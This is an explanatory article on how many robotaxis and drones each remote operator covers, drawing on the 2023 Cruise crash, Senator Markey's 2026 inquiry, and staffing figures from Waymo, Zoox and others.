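# Remote operator ratios for robotaxis and drone fleets

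## What do remote operators do, and what does a ratio count?

Robotaxis and delivery drones carry no driver or pilot, but people in distant control rooms, called remote operators, help them when needed. A machine that runs well needs help only some of the time, so one operator can cover several machines. The operator ratio is the number of machines per remote operator on duty. It affects what a fleet costs to run, and American regulators write it into some drone approvals.

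In November 2023, two news reports gave different staffing figures for the fleet of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The New York Times, in *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* (2023), reported 1.5 workers per vehicle, or about 0.7 vehicles per worker. In CNBC's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023), a spokesperson gave a figure of 15 to 20 vehicles per remote assistance agent. These figures can both be true because the newspaper counted the whole operations staff, while the spokesperson counted only the people who gave guidance to driverless vehicles. Readers therefore need to know what the counted workers did to interpret either figure.

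### Three kinds of remote work

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation. Its central concept, the dynamic driving task, covers everything a driver does from moment to moment, including steering, braking, watching the road and planning the next manoeuvre, but not choosing the destination. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that can perform all of this task for a sustained period. Kinds of remote work differ in how much of the task a person takes over.

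In remote assistance, a distant person gives information or advice when the system meets a situation it cannot manage, but the system still does all the driving. SAE International gives two examples. In one, a person supplies a new path around unannounced roadworks. In the other, a vehicle has stopped for an object in its lane, and a person looks through its cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the vehicle to continue. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme under SAE, published a best practice meant to end the confusion between assisting and driving. AVSC (2023) describes remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle". Companies rely heavily on that distinction. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) stresses that specialists at Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks,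 can advise a truck but have no means of driving it. The document is one of seven company replies to questions from US Senator Edward Markey.

In continuous monitoring, by contrast, a person must notice trouble without a prompt. SAE International illustrates the difference by noting that someone who hears a telephone ring was not necessarily monitoring it. EUCAD's *Remote management operations* (2024), from a European symposium on automated driving, defines remote monitoring as watching the state of vehicles, continuously or at intervals, to identify problems and respond promptly. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) denies that the company's agents do this for any vehicle or set of vehicles.

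In remote driving, a person does part or all of the driving task, steering, braking or accelerating in real time, and can overrule the automated system. Many people call this teleoperation, a word that SAE International avoids because writers use it inconsistently. Tesla permits remote driving as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph, according to its letter to Markey. One person can drive only one vehicle at a time, so the operator's ratio is one to one while driving, and the operator's other vehicles must wait or go to a colleague.

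The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. The definition of remote driving from BSI (2023), the British standards body, includes watching the road with a view to immediate, safety-critical intervention, so a person who never touches a control may still be a remote driver. Experts at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) had also not agreed on definitions of "remote intervention" and "remote interaction", according to a passage in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* that a proposed amendment would remove.

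### One request, step by step

AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* recounts an example from the consortium's document that illustrates an ordinary robotaxi request. Construction equipment blocks the lane, and temporary lines sprayed on the road lead onto the shoulder, where the vehicle may not normally drive. The automated system detects that the lines conflict with its usual rules. AVSC calls such a circumstance a trigger, and the system responds by requesting help and sending data from its cameras and other sensors.

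Vehicles from different companies behave differently while they wait for a response. Motional's robotaxis come to a safe stop and send a proposed plan with the request, according to the company's letter. Waymo's system may send a request even when it could confidently proceed, and it keeps working on the problem while it waits.

Software then looks for a free operator. Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests but connect to a vehicle only when the software assigns it to them. Waymo matches each request with an agent who holds a certificate for that type of task. A session is the period when an operator is connected to the vehicle. Waymo told Markey that the vast majority of requests resolve themselves before an agent answers, so requests will far outnumber answers. Comparing how often two fleets "need help" therefore requires knowing whether each company counted requests or answers.

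Our operator looks at the images and confirms that the vehicle may follow the painted lines. In other cases the operator might approve the vehicle's own plan, draw a different path or suggest a change of lane. Waymo puts the median one-way signal delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Most of the wait, which Waymo describes only as "a matter of seconds", is the time the operator takes to read the scene and decide.

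In the last step, the vehicle's system checks the operator's advice against what its sensors now detect, and may follow, delay or reject it. In an example from Waymo, a vehicle held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it, then went ahead once the road was clear. The companies designed the check to work this way, but it can fail. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote operator gave it incorrect information. When the session ends, the operator returns to the pool and takes the next request, probably from a different vehicle.

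This sequence begins only if the vehicle sends a request. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told AutoVision News that frequent calls might hurt a company's economics without being a safety problem. He said the danger is a vehicle that should call but does not, and is "driving confused without realizing it". An operator ratio would not reveal this failure, and may even make a fleet that fails to request help look cheaper to staff.

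### When no answer comes

If the operator is busy, the connection drops or the advice does not help, the vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition. SAE International defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. If a specialist at Aurora does not respond, safety should not be affected, because the truck would carry out a manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A Motional vehicle stays stopped, and the company may send someone out to it.

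A vehicle in a "minimal risk condition" can still block traffic. SAE International's notes allow the manoeuvre to end on the shoulder, back at a depot, or with the vehicle stopped in its own travel path. A robotaxi standing in a live lane can therefore satisfy the definition while a bus or an ambulance waits behind it. The consortium's later paper on the subject, AVSC (2025), classifies the stopped conditions and their names.

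This safe state makes high ratios conceivable. If a vehicle can always stop and wait, having too few operators causes delay, and the company can decide how much delay to tolerate, though part of it falls on passengers and other traffic. Markey's office objects that this argument assumes the vehicle can reach its safe stop without the operator's guidance. That assumption seems to be the argument's weak point, because a vehicle that can't identify the shoulder may need an operator's help to stop there.

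### How a drone pilot's work differs

A delivery drone usually flies a planned route on autopilot, so its pilot, too, seldom steers by hand. But the pilot is responsible for the whole flight and has to keep track of weather, other aircraft and the drone's condition whether or not the drone sends an alert. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations and a former naval aviator, drew a similar contrast with aviation when he rejected Markey's comparison of his agents to aircraft dispatchers, who actively follow a flight for its whole duration. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, proposed a rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight that kept to the aviation pattern, with a "flight coordinator" who would watch flights and intervene when needed.

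Waiting for help is also harder in the air. A parked robotaxi can wait an hour while an operator handles other requests. A hovering drone drains its battery as it waits, and a fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, so it has to circle, turn back or land. "20 drones per pilot" therefore normally means that one person monitors 20 flights, while "20 robotaxis per assistant" means that one person is available to help 20 vehicles if they need it.

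### What goes into the fraction

Even within one kind of work, the ratio depends on who and what is counted. Aurora runs around the clock on 12-hour shifts, and its specialists alternate between three and four working days a week. They average 42 of the week's 168 hours, so Aurora must employ at least four people to keep one position staffed, before anyone takes leave. Breaks further reduce the number of people working at once. Most agents at May Mobility, another driverless vehicle company, work from 9:45 am to 6 pm, with 6 hours and 55 minutes of active time, so on average about a sixth of the people on shift are away from their screens.

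A ratio also depends on which jobs a company counts. SAE International's list of fleet operations includes dispatch, repairs and dealing with the police, and a company can count all of those workers or none. SAE treats dispatch and assistance as separate functions even when the same person performs both, so a worker who spends half a shift on each is one employee but provides only half a shift of assistance. Waymo's assistance agents include people who check whether a cabin is clean and people who respond to collisions. Job titles can also be misleading. In its letter, Motional says it does not use "Remote Assistance Operators", but it describes agents with a different title who approve and suggest paths for its vehicles.

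These choices can change the ratio substantially, as an invented example shows. A company owns 600 robotaxis. At five o'clock on a weekday, 450 are in service and the rest are charging or under repair. Of those 450, 360 are moving and 90 are waiting for a fare. The company employs 900 support workers, including 120 remote assistance agents. Because of leave, training and days off, it needs five agents on the payroll for each one on duty, so 24 are on duty at that hour. Four of them are on a break and 20 are at their desks. Six of the 24 are certified to handle collisions.

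| Vehicles counted | People counted | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|
| 600 owned | 900 support workers employed | 0.7 |
| 600 owned | 120 assistance agents employed | 5 |
| 360 moving | 24 agents on duty | 15 |
| 360 moving | 20 agents at their desks | 18 |
| 450 in service | 24 agents on duty | 19 |
| 600 owned | 24 agents on duty | 25 |
| 600 owned | 20 agents at their desks | 30 |
| 360 moving | 6 agents certified for collisions | 60 |

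Each person's workload at this company is the same in every row. The top row and the row for moving vehicles per agent on duty are close to the two figures given for Cruise's fleet, so those two figures need not contradict each other.

A city's ratio also depends on whether agents serve one city or all of them. Suppose 240 of the moving vehicles are in one city, 80 in a second and 40 in a third, and each city has its own team, of 12, 6 and 6 agents. The local ratios are then 20, about 13 and about 7 vehicles per agent, and vehicles in the largest city may queue while agents in the smallest sit idle. If the company pools its agents so that any of them can serve any city, the ratio is 15 everywhere. The company-wide figure is 15 in both cases.

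### Observed, planned and required ratios

An observed ratio describes past staffing. Cruise, for example, reported 15 to 20 vehicles per operator but gave no date or hour. Another ratio can be calculated from Waymo's figures for 17 February 2026, but they compare about 70 agents on duty with the whole fleet of 3,000 vehicles rather than the number moving at the time.

A planned ratio is the one a company intends to staff for. Waymo told Markey that it tracks requests by city and time of day, along with projected trips and mileage, to ensure adequate staffing. It also said it expects requests per mile to keep falling. It withheld the ratio as confidential. Markey had also asked for internal policies on ratios. Replying for Aurora, Interiano listed the topics its policies cover but gave no number. Such plans can change with the next software release, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

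A required ratio is legally binding because a regulator has set it in a rule, a permit or an individual approval. It is normally a maximum. Permission to fly 20 drones per pilot does not show how many drones pilots actually fly, or that a pilot can comfortably handle 20. The ratio also constrains a company only as far as its wording defines which vehicles and which operators count. Under a cap of 20 vehicles per operator on duty, the invented company would comply if the regulator counted only moving vehicles (15 per operator), but would be in breach if the regulator counted all the vehicles the company owns (25 per operator).

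## What did Cruise reveal about its remote staffing in 2023?

Cruise's figure of 15 to 20 vehicles per agent became public because of a crash. On 2 October 2023, one of its driverless cars ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Over the next five weeks, California suspended the company's driverless permit, reporters asked how much human help its cars needed, and Cruise gave several figures over two days.

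Most of what outsiders know about the crash comes from a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, wrote the report and attached a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise also hired.

### The crash

At about 9:29 pm, a Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a red light at Market Street. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane but paused in the Nissan's, and the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. She went over its bonnet and roof and fell into the path of the Cruise car.

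The pedestrian landed about 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. Exponent calculated that this was the last moment when braking could have prevented contact. The car started braking about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but it listed the software's failure to anticipate that she might end up in the car's lane as a contributing factor.

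The software was at fault for what happened next. After any collision, Cruise's system estimated the severity from what the car had hit and which side of the car had hit it, then chose a manoeuvre to match. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The system therefore wrongly placed her beside the car and chose its manoeuvre for a side impact. It had also lost track of her as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this made no difference, because at this step the system treated anything other than a motor vehicle as a possible person.

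The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over in the outermost lane after a side impact. Although it had already stopped in that lane, its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the system rejected the spot and drove on at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. Her legs were against the left rear wheel, which turned at a different speed from the others, and the system registered a fault and stopped the car. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet, since its programming allowed it to travel up to 100 feet looking for a place to stop. The pull-over was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, the same safe stop that a robotaxi relies on when no operator answers.

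### What the remote staff saw

Cruise staffed its remote assistance control room in Scottsdale, Arizona, around the clock. *In a single night* (Mathews, 2024) reported that agents there received a three-second video of the crash only after the car had registered a side collision and begun to pull over.

The investigators did not establish the exact second an agent connected, and Cruise's internal messages conflict. At 3:45 the next morning, Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, wrote that in the first remote assistance session the car was stopped almost beside the Nissan, then drove forward one or two car lengths. At 6:25, Gil West, the chief operating officer, told other executives that the car had moved "before RA connection". Both could be right if the recording began at the collision and a person joined a few seconds later.

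The agents' own accounts contain little detail. Quinn Emanuel quotes notes that a Cruise employee took while interviewing members of the team on 10 and 12 October. One agent reported seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet of the Cruise car and said that "you could see and hear the bumps". Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side", which suggests that somebody was watching while it moved. The first account does not fit Exponent's reconstruction, in which the woman was on the Nissan's bonnet, or either of the early videos. The three-second clip had sound but began at the collision, while a 14-second clip that arrived at 9:32 pm showed the Nissan throwing her but was silent. The agent may have been combining several things seen that evening.

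Quinn Emanuel could not ask, because it learned of these two agents only after Cruise's layoffs in December. One declined an interview and the other did not respond. A third agent, who was on shift that evening, told Mathews that nobody at Cruise had ever been in touch about the crash.

Could an agent have stopped the car? Exponent's timings leave very little room for it.

| Seconds after the car hit the pedestrian | Event |
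|---|---|
| 1.78 | The car comes to its first stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 3 | Earliest moment at which the three-second clip could be complete |
| 5.8 | The wheel fault triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Cruise later told CNBC that agents answered more than 98% of sessions within 3 seconds. An agent who connected 3 seconds after the impact would have had 2.8 seconds before the car began to stop by itself. According to Exponent, drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and those drivers are already looking at the road. An agent would also have had to understand an unfamiliar scene, and the command would have taken time to reach the car. A very quick agent might have shortened the drag a little, but could hardly have prevented it.

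It isn't clear whether agents had a command to stop a moving car. West's message mentions an "e-stop" but not who or what triggered it, and Exponent attributes the stop to the wheel fault. Firefighters and police later told the remote agent to disable the car and keep it parked, so agents could probably keep a stationary car from moving.

Exponent attributes the mistaken label "minor collision", which led to the pull-over, to the automated system. One passage of Quinn Emanuel's report attributes it to the remote assistance team, but Exponent's account is much more plausible. The car moved off less than two seconds after impact, too soon for a person to have assessed the collision, and the meeting notes behind Quinn Emanuel's passage record only that it was "detected" as minor.

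At a meeting on 3 October, a representative of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked whether remote assistance could detect that the pedestrian was trapped. Wood said it could, and that the car's sensors could too. His second answer was true only in that a side camera captured her legs. The software briefly detected them but never recognised or tracked them.

The investigation has other limits. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. He observed in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) that the firm documented Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, which blacked out much of the technical detail before publication.

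### Five figures in a few days

On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit, partly because it believed the company had concealed the pull-over. Cruise then took its cars off the road nationwide. Early the next month, The New York Times reported the figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle. It also reported that workers intervened to assist the cars every 2.5 to 5 miles, citing two people familiar with the operations. It said these workers frequently had to do something to control a car remotely.

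Vogt replied on Hacker News, an online forum for programmers, that the mileage figure showed how often cars opened a remote assistance session, not how often a person intervened. He said cars often opened a session before they were certain they needed help, and many resolved the problem before anyone looked. Many other sessions were requests to confirm that it was safe to proceed, which took seconds. Some took longer and involved guiding the car through a difficult situation. Overall, he wrote, Cruise's cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time in complex urban environments.

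A spokesperson gave CNBC the remaining figures the next day: a session every four to five miles, more than 98% of sessions answered within 3 seconds, and roughly one agent for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles. She denied that agents controlled the cars and said they provided "wayfinding intel". Each agent had passed background and driving record checks and completed two weeks of training.

Sessions were so frequent that slow answers to even 2% of them would be a lot. At one session every four to five miles, up to one slow answer would occur for every 200 to 250 miles a car drove, or as many as 4,000 to 5,000 per million miles across a fleet. Cruise did not say how long these waits were, or whether "answered" meant that an agent had connected or had given useful advice.

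### Why the two ratios differ so much

At 1.5 workers per vehicle, 15 to 20 vehicles would have 22 to 30 workers, whereas Cruise counted one agent for that many vehicles. The figures differ mostly because the Times also included other jobs.

The Scottsdale centre alone had a customer service team, an incident and crisis team and a roadside dispatch team, according to Mathews. Cruise also sent staff to its cars in the street, and the first of them reached the crash within 10 to 15 minutes. The agents also monitored human drivers in Cruise's test vehicles, and alerted a supervisor if a driver let go of the wheel or began to blink too slowly. Cruise gave its ratio for "driverless operations", so the ratio presumably excluded this monitoring.

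Shifts explain another part of the gap. The Times reported a fleet of 400 cars, which would mean 600 workers at 1.5 per car. If all 400 cars were in service, the company's ratio implies 20 to 27 agents on duty at a time. Agents worked four ten-hour days a week, so Cruise would have needed about 85 to 110 of them for round-the-clock coverage, before allowing for leave. That would leave around 500 people in other jobs, which is plausible for a company running taxis in several cities. The calculation can't confirm either ratio, and the fleet size is also uncertain, since Cruise's recall after the crash covered 950 automated driving systems.

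### Vogt's argument about scale

Vogt also wrote that Cruise had intentionally overstaffed remote assistance because it had a small fleet and had to handle local bursts of requests. He expected a larger fleet to need fewer operators per car.

A larger fleet can need fewer remote agents per car even if its software doesn't improve, because chance variation in demand grows more slowly than average demand. Suppose that cars need help independently of one another, and that a small fleet has four cars in session with agents on average. The standard deviation is two (the square root of four), so a company that wants a margin of two standard deviations needs eight agents. A fleet 25 times larger would have 100 cars in session on average, with a standard deviation of ten, so the same margin would require 120 agents. That is only 15 times as many agents for 25 times as many cars, so each agent covers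 two-thirds more cars.

The calculation assumes that requests are independent, but in a local burst they aren't. If a street closure stops ten cars at once, a company can handle the burst more easily as it grows, provided it has agents to spare in other cities. But if the company also puts more cars on that street, the closure will stop more of them. Vogt's argument is therefore stronger for a company that expands into new cities than for one that adds cars in the same city.

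Cruise's other figures don't establish how much spare capacity its remote agents had. If each car needed help 2–4% of the time, an agent covering 15 to 20 cars would have been busy between 30% and 80% of the time. Staffing would be generous at 30%, but 80% would leave little slack for a burst of requests. Vogt did not promise to reduce the help each car received. He wrote that at 2–4% "there isn't a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further", and that having people review some situations was useful.

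### Did frequent help mean the cars were not autonomous?

Many critics thought so. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* treated the figures as more evidence that AI does not really function by itself and depends on a largely invisible workforce. Some online commentators were wrong, for the reasons above, to go further and read the Times's figure as 1.5 remote operators per car, which would have made the service little more than remote-controlled taxis.

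*Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* argues the opposite, that asking for help a few times an hour has no bearing on safety and does not hurt commercial viability. The commercial claim is reasonable if one agent really can cover 15 or more cars. The safety claim needs more support because it depends on why the cars were asking for help. Requesting confirmation before passing a parked lorry is cautious, but former employees also described to Mathews cars that froze in the middle of a four-way junction. One of them said the vehicles "were not ready", although another said Cruise had tested them thoroughly before launch.

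Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and former adviser to NHTSA, was less concerned with the label than with how companies used remote staff. She told CNBC that keeping people on call was standard in drones and robotics, but that people in monitoring jobs can lose attention or even fall asleep. She wanted to know whether the car had called for help on 2 October and what the person who answered had done.

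Cruise declined to tell CNBC whether the crash had triggered a call, whether an agent had authorised the car to move, or whether any employee had called 911. The investigation later showed that the software had started the pull-over but left much of Cummings's second question unanswered. Nobody published how many cars each agent was covering that evening.

Cruise did not disclose the total number of agents, how the staffing ratio varied between quiet and busy periods, or the share of sessions in which a person contributed anything. Without that last figure, the rate of one session every four to five miles does not show how often the cars needed human help. Neither outside investigation tested the staffing figures. Quinn Emanuel excluded the safety of Cruise's operations from its review, and Exponent excluded the company's wider safety systems.

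### The end of the service

Vogt resigned in November 2023. Cruise laid off about 900 employees, roughly a quarter of its staff, and later let many contractors go. With no cars to assist, the agents in Scottsdale spent their shifts labelling video clips. Cruise paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million, Mathews reported, and proposed a fine of $112,500 to settle with the state's Public Utilities Commission. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission also opened investigations, according to Smart Cities Dive.

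In May 2024 Cruise announced it would resume testing in Phoenix, with a human driver in every car. General Motors ended the robotaxi programme that December (Mathews, 2024, *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*). Cruise never ran the larger fleet that would have tested Vogt's prediction.

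## How many robotaxis does each remote worker cover at Waymo, Zoox and Tesla?

Waymo, a sister company of Google, built a fleet several times the size of Cruise's. In February 2026 it disclosed that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any given time, for some 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles per agent, more than double Cruise's figure, although the two companies may have counted vehicles differently. A US senator put the same questions to Tesla and to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but neither gave a ratio or the numbers needed to calculate one.

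### Fourteen questions to seven companies

On 3 February 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His 14 questions covered how often vehicles needed help, where the operators worked, what qualifications they held, how long signals took to reach them and how the companies kept hackers out. His staff sent follow-up questions and then wrote a report on the answers. Markey's office said all seven companies refused to disclose how often their operators intervene.

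Two of the questions were relevant to ratios. Companies were asked for their internal policies, which would have shown their planned ratios, and for the number of operators at each location, which would have helped outsiders estimate the observed ratios. No company's letter included a policy, and only Waymo's gave a number of people. May Mobility described its team as "relatively small". The others said where their operators worked but not how many there were.

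The question about frequency also covered the share of sessions that led to human input altering the vehicle's driving plan. Cruise never gave that figure in 2023 either. The companies had different reasons for withholding it. Waymo wrote to Markey that its request rates were a trade secret that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. Nuro, which develops driving software for other manufacturers' vehicles, cited security, privacy and confidentiality. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies, and Tesla skipped the question. May Mobility objected that its number could mislead because the industry has no standard way of counting.

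May Mobility's point is reasonable, since there can be far more requests than answers. But a company can publish its definition with its number, and readers could at least compare that company's figures from year to year.

Motional came closest to an answer. It wrote that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 helped vehicles past unusual stationary obstacles, and that this share had fallen to about 6% by March 2026. The need for help may have dropped a lot, but the percentages alone can't establish that. Suppose Motional had 100 interactions over some distance in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other ten stayed constant, a 6% share would mean fewer than 11 interactions over the same distance in March 2026. But the share would also be 6% if the 90 stayed constant and all other interactions rose to 1,410. The second case is far-fetched, but the percentages can't rule out something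 in between.

### Where Waymo's figure comes from

Waymo had been reluctant to give any number. At a congressional hearing in February 2026, Futurism reported, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, declined to say how many remote staff the company employed. On 17 February Waymo published the figure of 70 in a blog post, on the date of its reply to Markey. In that reply it classed operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential business information, while also giving the two numbers from which anyone can calculate a rough one. It gave weekly mileage and trips as well, which allow two further calculations:

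- 3,000 vehicles ÷ 70 agents = about 43 vehicles per agent
- 70 agents × 168 hours in a week = 11,760 agent-hours a week
- 4,000,000 miles a week ÷ 11,760 agent-hours = about 340 miles per agent-hour
- 400,000 trips a week ÷ 11,760 agent-hours = about 34 trips per agent-hour

These results are approximate. If "approximately 70" means 65 to 75, the first ratio is between 40 and 46. Waymo said it drove more than 4 million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides, so the last two results are slightly low.

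A bigger problem is that the 3,000 vehicles are the whole fleet, including cars that were charging, under repair or parked. The mileage gives an estimate of how many were on a journey. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles an hour, averaged over day and night. Waymo gave no average speed, but at 15 mph with stops included, about 1,590 cars would have been on a journey at a typical moment, and at 20 mph about 1,190. That is between 17 and 23 cars for each of the 70 agents.

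This range overlaps with Cruise's 15 to 20. The jump from there to 43 is much weaker evidence than it appears for Kyle Vogt's prediction that a larger fleet would need fewer operators per car, because the two figures may not count the same cars. Cruise did not say whether it counted moving cars or all cars in service. Waymo's cars in service numbered somewhere between those on a journey and the whole 3,000, so its comparable ratio could be anything from 17 to 43. The improvement on Cruise may therefore be large or close to nothing.

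Waymo's staffing level limits how much help its cars can receive. With 1,190 to 1,590 cars moving, 70 agents could attend to at most 4% to 6% of driving time, even if they never paused. Vogt put Cruise's share of driving time with remote help at 2–4%, so the limit alone does not prove that Waymo's cars need less help than Cruise's did.

The mileage is a better hint. Cruise's cars opened a session every four to five miles. If Waymo's had done the same, each agent would have received 68 to 85 requests an hour and had 42 to 53 seconds to answer each one, with no breaks in between. Agents could hardly keep that up through a shift, so either Waymo's cars send requests less often than Cruise's did, or many requests lapse before an agent gets to them, or both, as Waymo claims.

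Those lapsed requests make any ratio harder to interpret. If a car usually resolves the problem while it waits, a slow reply often does no harm, and a company can run with fewer agents than its request count would suggest. But lapsed requests can also hide a staff shortage, because a request that lapses after two minutes, with traffic building up behind the car, would count as resolved without human help, just like one that lapses after two seconds. Waymo did not publish how long the slowest requests take.

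Waymo's figure of 70 remote agents is the number on duty at one time, although Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reported that the company "employs only 70." Waymo has not disclosed the total, but it gave Markey examples of nine-hour shifts, such as 5 am to 2 pm. If agents each work five such shifts a week, Waymo would need at least 260 of them to keep 70 positions filled around the clock, before any leave or sickness.

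The number also doesn't cover everyone who keeps the cars running. Waymo told Markey that the agents are a small portion of its support staff, which includes mechanics, cleaners, electricians and security guards. Jalopnik reported that each depot has about 70 workers, coincidentally the same as the number of agents on duty. Understanding AI, a newsletter that Human Progress quoted, said that needing so few agents had big implications for Waymo's commercial viability. That is fair for remote assistance, but the savings on agents are little guide to the cost of the depots.

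### Waymo's pool and its senior team

Waymo's agents work as a single pool, so no agent has a fixed set of 43 cars. An agent who logs out for a break leaves the pool immediately, and the software sends the work to someone else.

Agents are certified for different tasks, so an average does not show how varied the pool is. The most complex tasks go to the Event Response Team, senior agents who all work in the United States. They respond to collisions, talk to passengers and the police, arrange towing and collect the data that regulators require.

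Waymo did not say how large its Event Response Team is, but its letter gives enough information to estimate an upper limit. About half of Waymo's agents work in the United States, including the entire team. If the same split applies to the agents on duty, at most about 35 team members work at once, so each covers at least 86 vehicles. The true number of vehicles per member is probably higher, since some of the American agents presumably do ordinary assistance. The team's work must also take longer. An agent can confirm a path in seconds, whereas dealing with a crash involves a passenger, a police officer and a tow truck. A few serious incidents at the same time could occupy much of the team while other agents sat idle.

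The team also has a tool that is Waymo's closest equivalent to remote driving. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained team member can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo told Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training.

The other half of the agents work in two cities in the Philippines, and Waymo has American centres in Arizona and Michigan. The overseas agents work for contractors, under Waymo's supervision. They must hold a Philippine driving licence, show a set level of English and learn the road rules of the places where the cars drive. Among the seven companies, Markey's office found only Waymo using operators abroad. It objected that these agents do not need an American licence, and that the distance adds delay and security risks. The criticism has come from both parties.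 The Republican congressman Buddy Carter has also raised concerns, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

If one of Waymo's four centres fails, the company's software reassigns its work to the others, and Waymo can call in more agents. If both Philippine centres lost their connection at once, about 35 agents would be left to cover 3,000 vehicles until more arrived, and the ratio would double to 86 vehicles per agent.

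### How the ratio may have changed since February

Waymo's fleet has grown by half since it published the staffing figure. *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026) gives the fleet's approximate size in June. By the end of November, a further recall covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Trips also rose, to about 500,000 a week across 11 cities, as *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (Axios, 2026) reported in August.

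Waymo does not appear to have published a newer count of agents as of early December 2026. For each fleet size, the table gives the ratio if Waymo had hired no more agents and the number of agents on duty it would need to keep the ratio at 43. The last row uses a plan for 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, reported in an InsideEVs headline.

| Date | Vehicles | Vehicles per agent with 70 on duty | Agents on duty needed for 43 vehicles each |
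|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 3,000 | 43 | 70 |
| June 2026 | 3,800 | 54 | 89 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | 64 | 105 |
| End of 2027 (planned) | 20,000 | 286 | 467 |

Each remote agent at Waymo probably covered between 43 and 64 robotaxis in November. Waymo told Markey that requests for help grow more slowly than mileage and that its staffing would change accordingly, so it evidently did not plan to add agents as fast as cars. But it had also entered new cities, where its cars may encounter unfamiliar road layouts and need help more often.

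The cars' routes also changed. California banned Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, and the company then withdrew its cars from freeways across the country, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. A car crossing a city on ordinary streets meets more junctions and blocked lanes than one on a freeway, and may need more advice per mile. Such a change could alter agents' workload considerably without changing the number of vehicles per agent.

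### Zoox's tacticians

Zoox calls its remote staff "TeleGuidance tacticians". They work in several centres in the United States, and Zoox's software lets them see and hear what a car detects and see what it is planning to do next. Zoox says tacticians only advise the cars, as Waymo's agents do, and never drive them.

It is unclear whether Zoox's tacticians watch cars that haven't requested help. Zoox told Markey in its letter that TeleGuidance "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet" but that tacticians are not "in the loop" until a car requests help. NHTSA, relying on what Zoox had told it, wrote in the letter exempting Zoox's vehicles from certain federal standards that tacticians "will monitor the operation to ensure passenger and vehicle safety". The Robot Report went further in an undated article about an expansion of Zoox's service area, describing "human-in-the-loop" operators who monitor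 each ride in real time because the cars have no steering wheel or onboard safety driver.

These accounts imply very different ratios. A person who follows every turn and stop of a ride can't watch many cars at once, while someone who watches a map of the fleet and opens a car's cameras only when the car requests help could cover dozens. Zoox may have begun by watching every ride and relaxed the practice as its software improved, in which case all three descriptions were accurate when they were made. Or it may use "monitor" throughout to mean the lighter supervision. Its letter supports the second reading for March 2026 but doesn't state how many cars appear on one tactician's screen.

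An incident from that summer is consistent with help on request. On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox car drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, where firefighters had not yet put out cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed under a tactician's guidance. In this account the tactician became involved after the car stopped, although a person watching all along might not have been able to intervene sooner.

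Zoox said more about what it does when its tacticians are busy. It tracks their utilization, the share of their time spent on sessions, in real time across all its centres. When utilization gets too high, Zoox can call in more tacticians, transfer sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to passengers.

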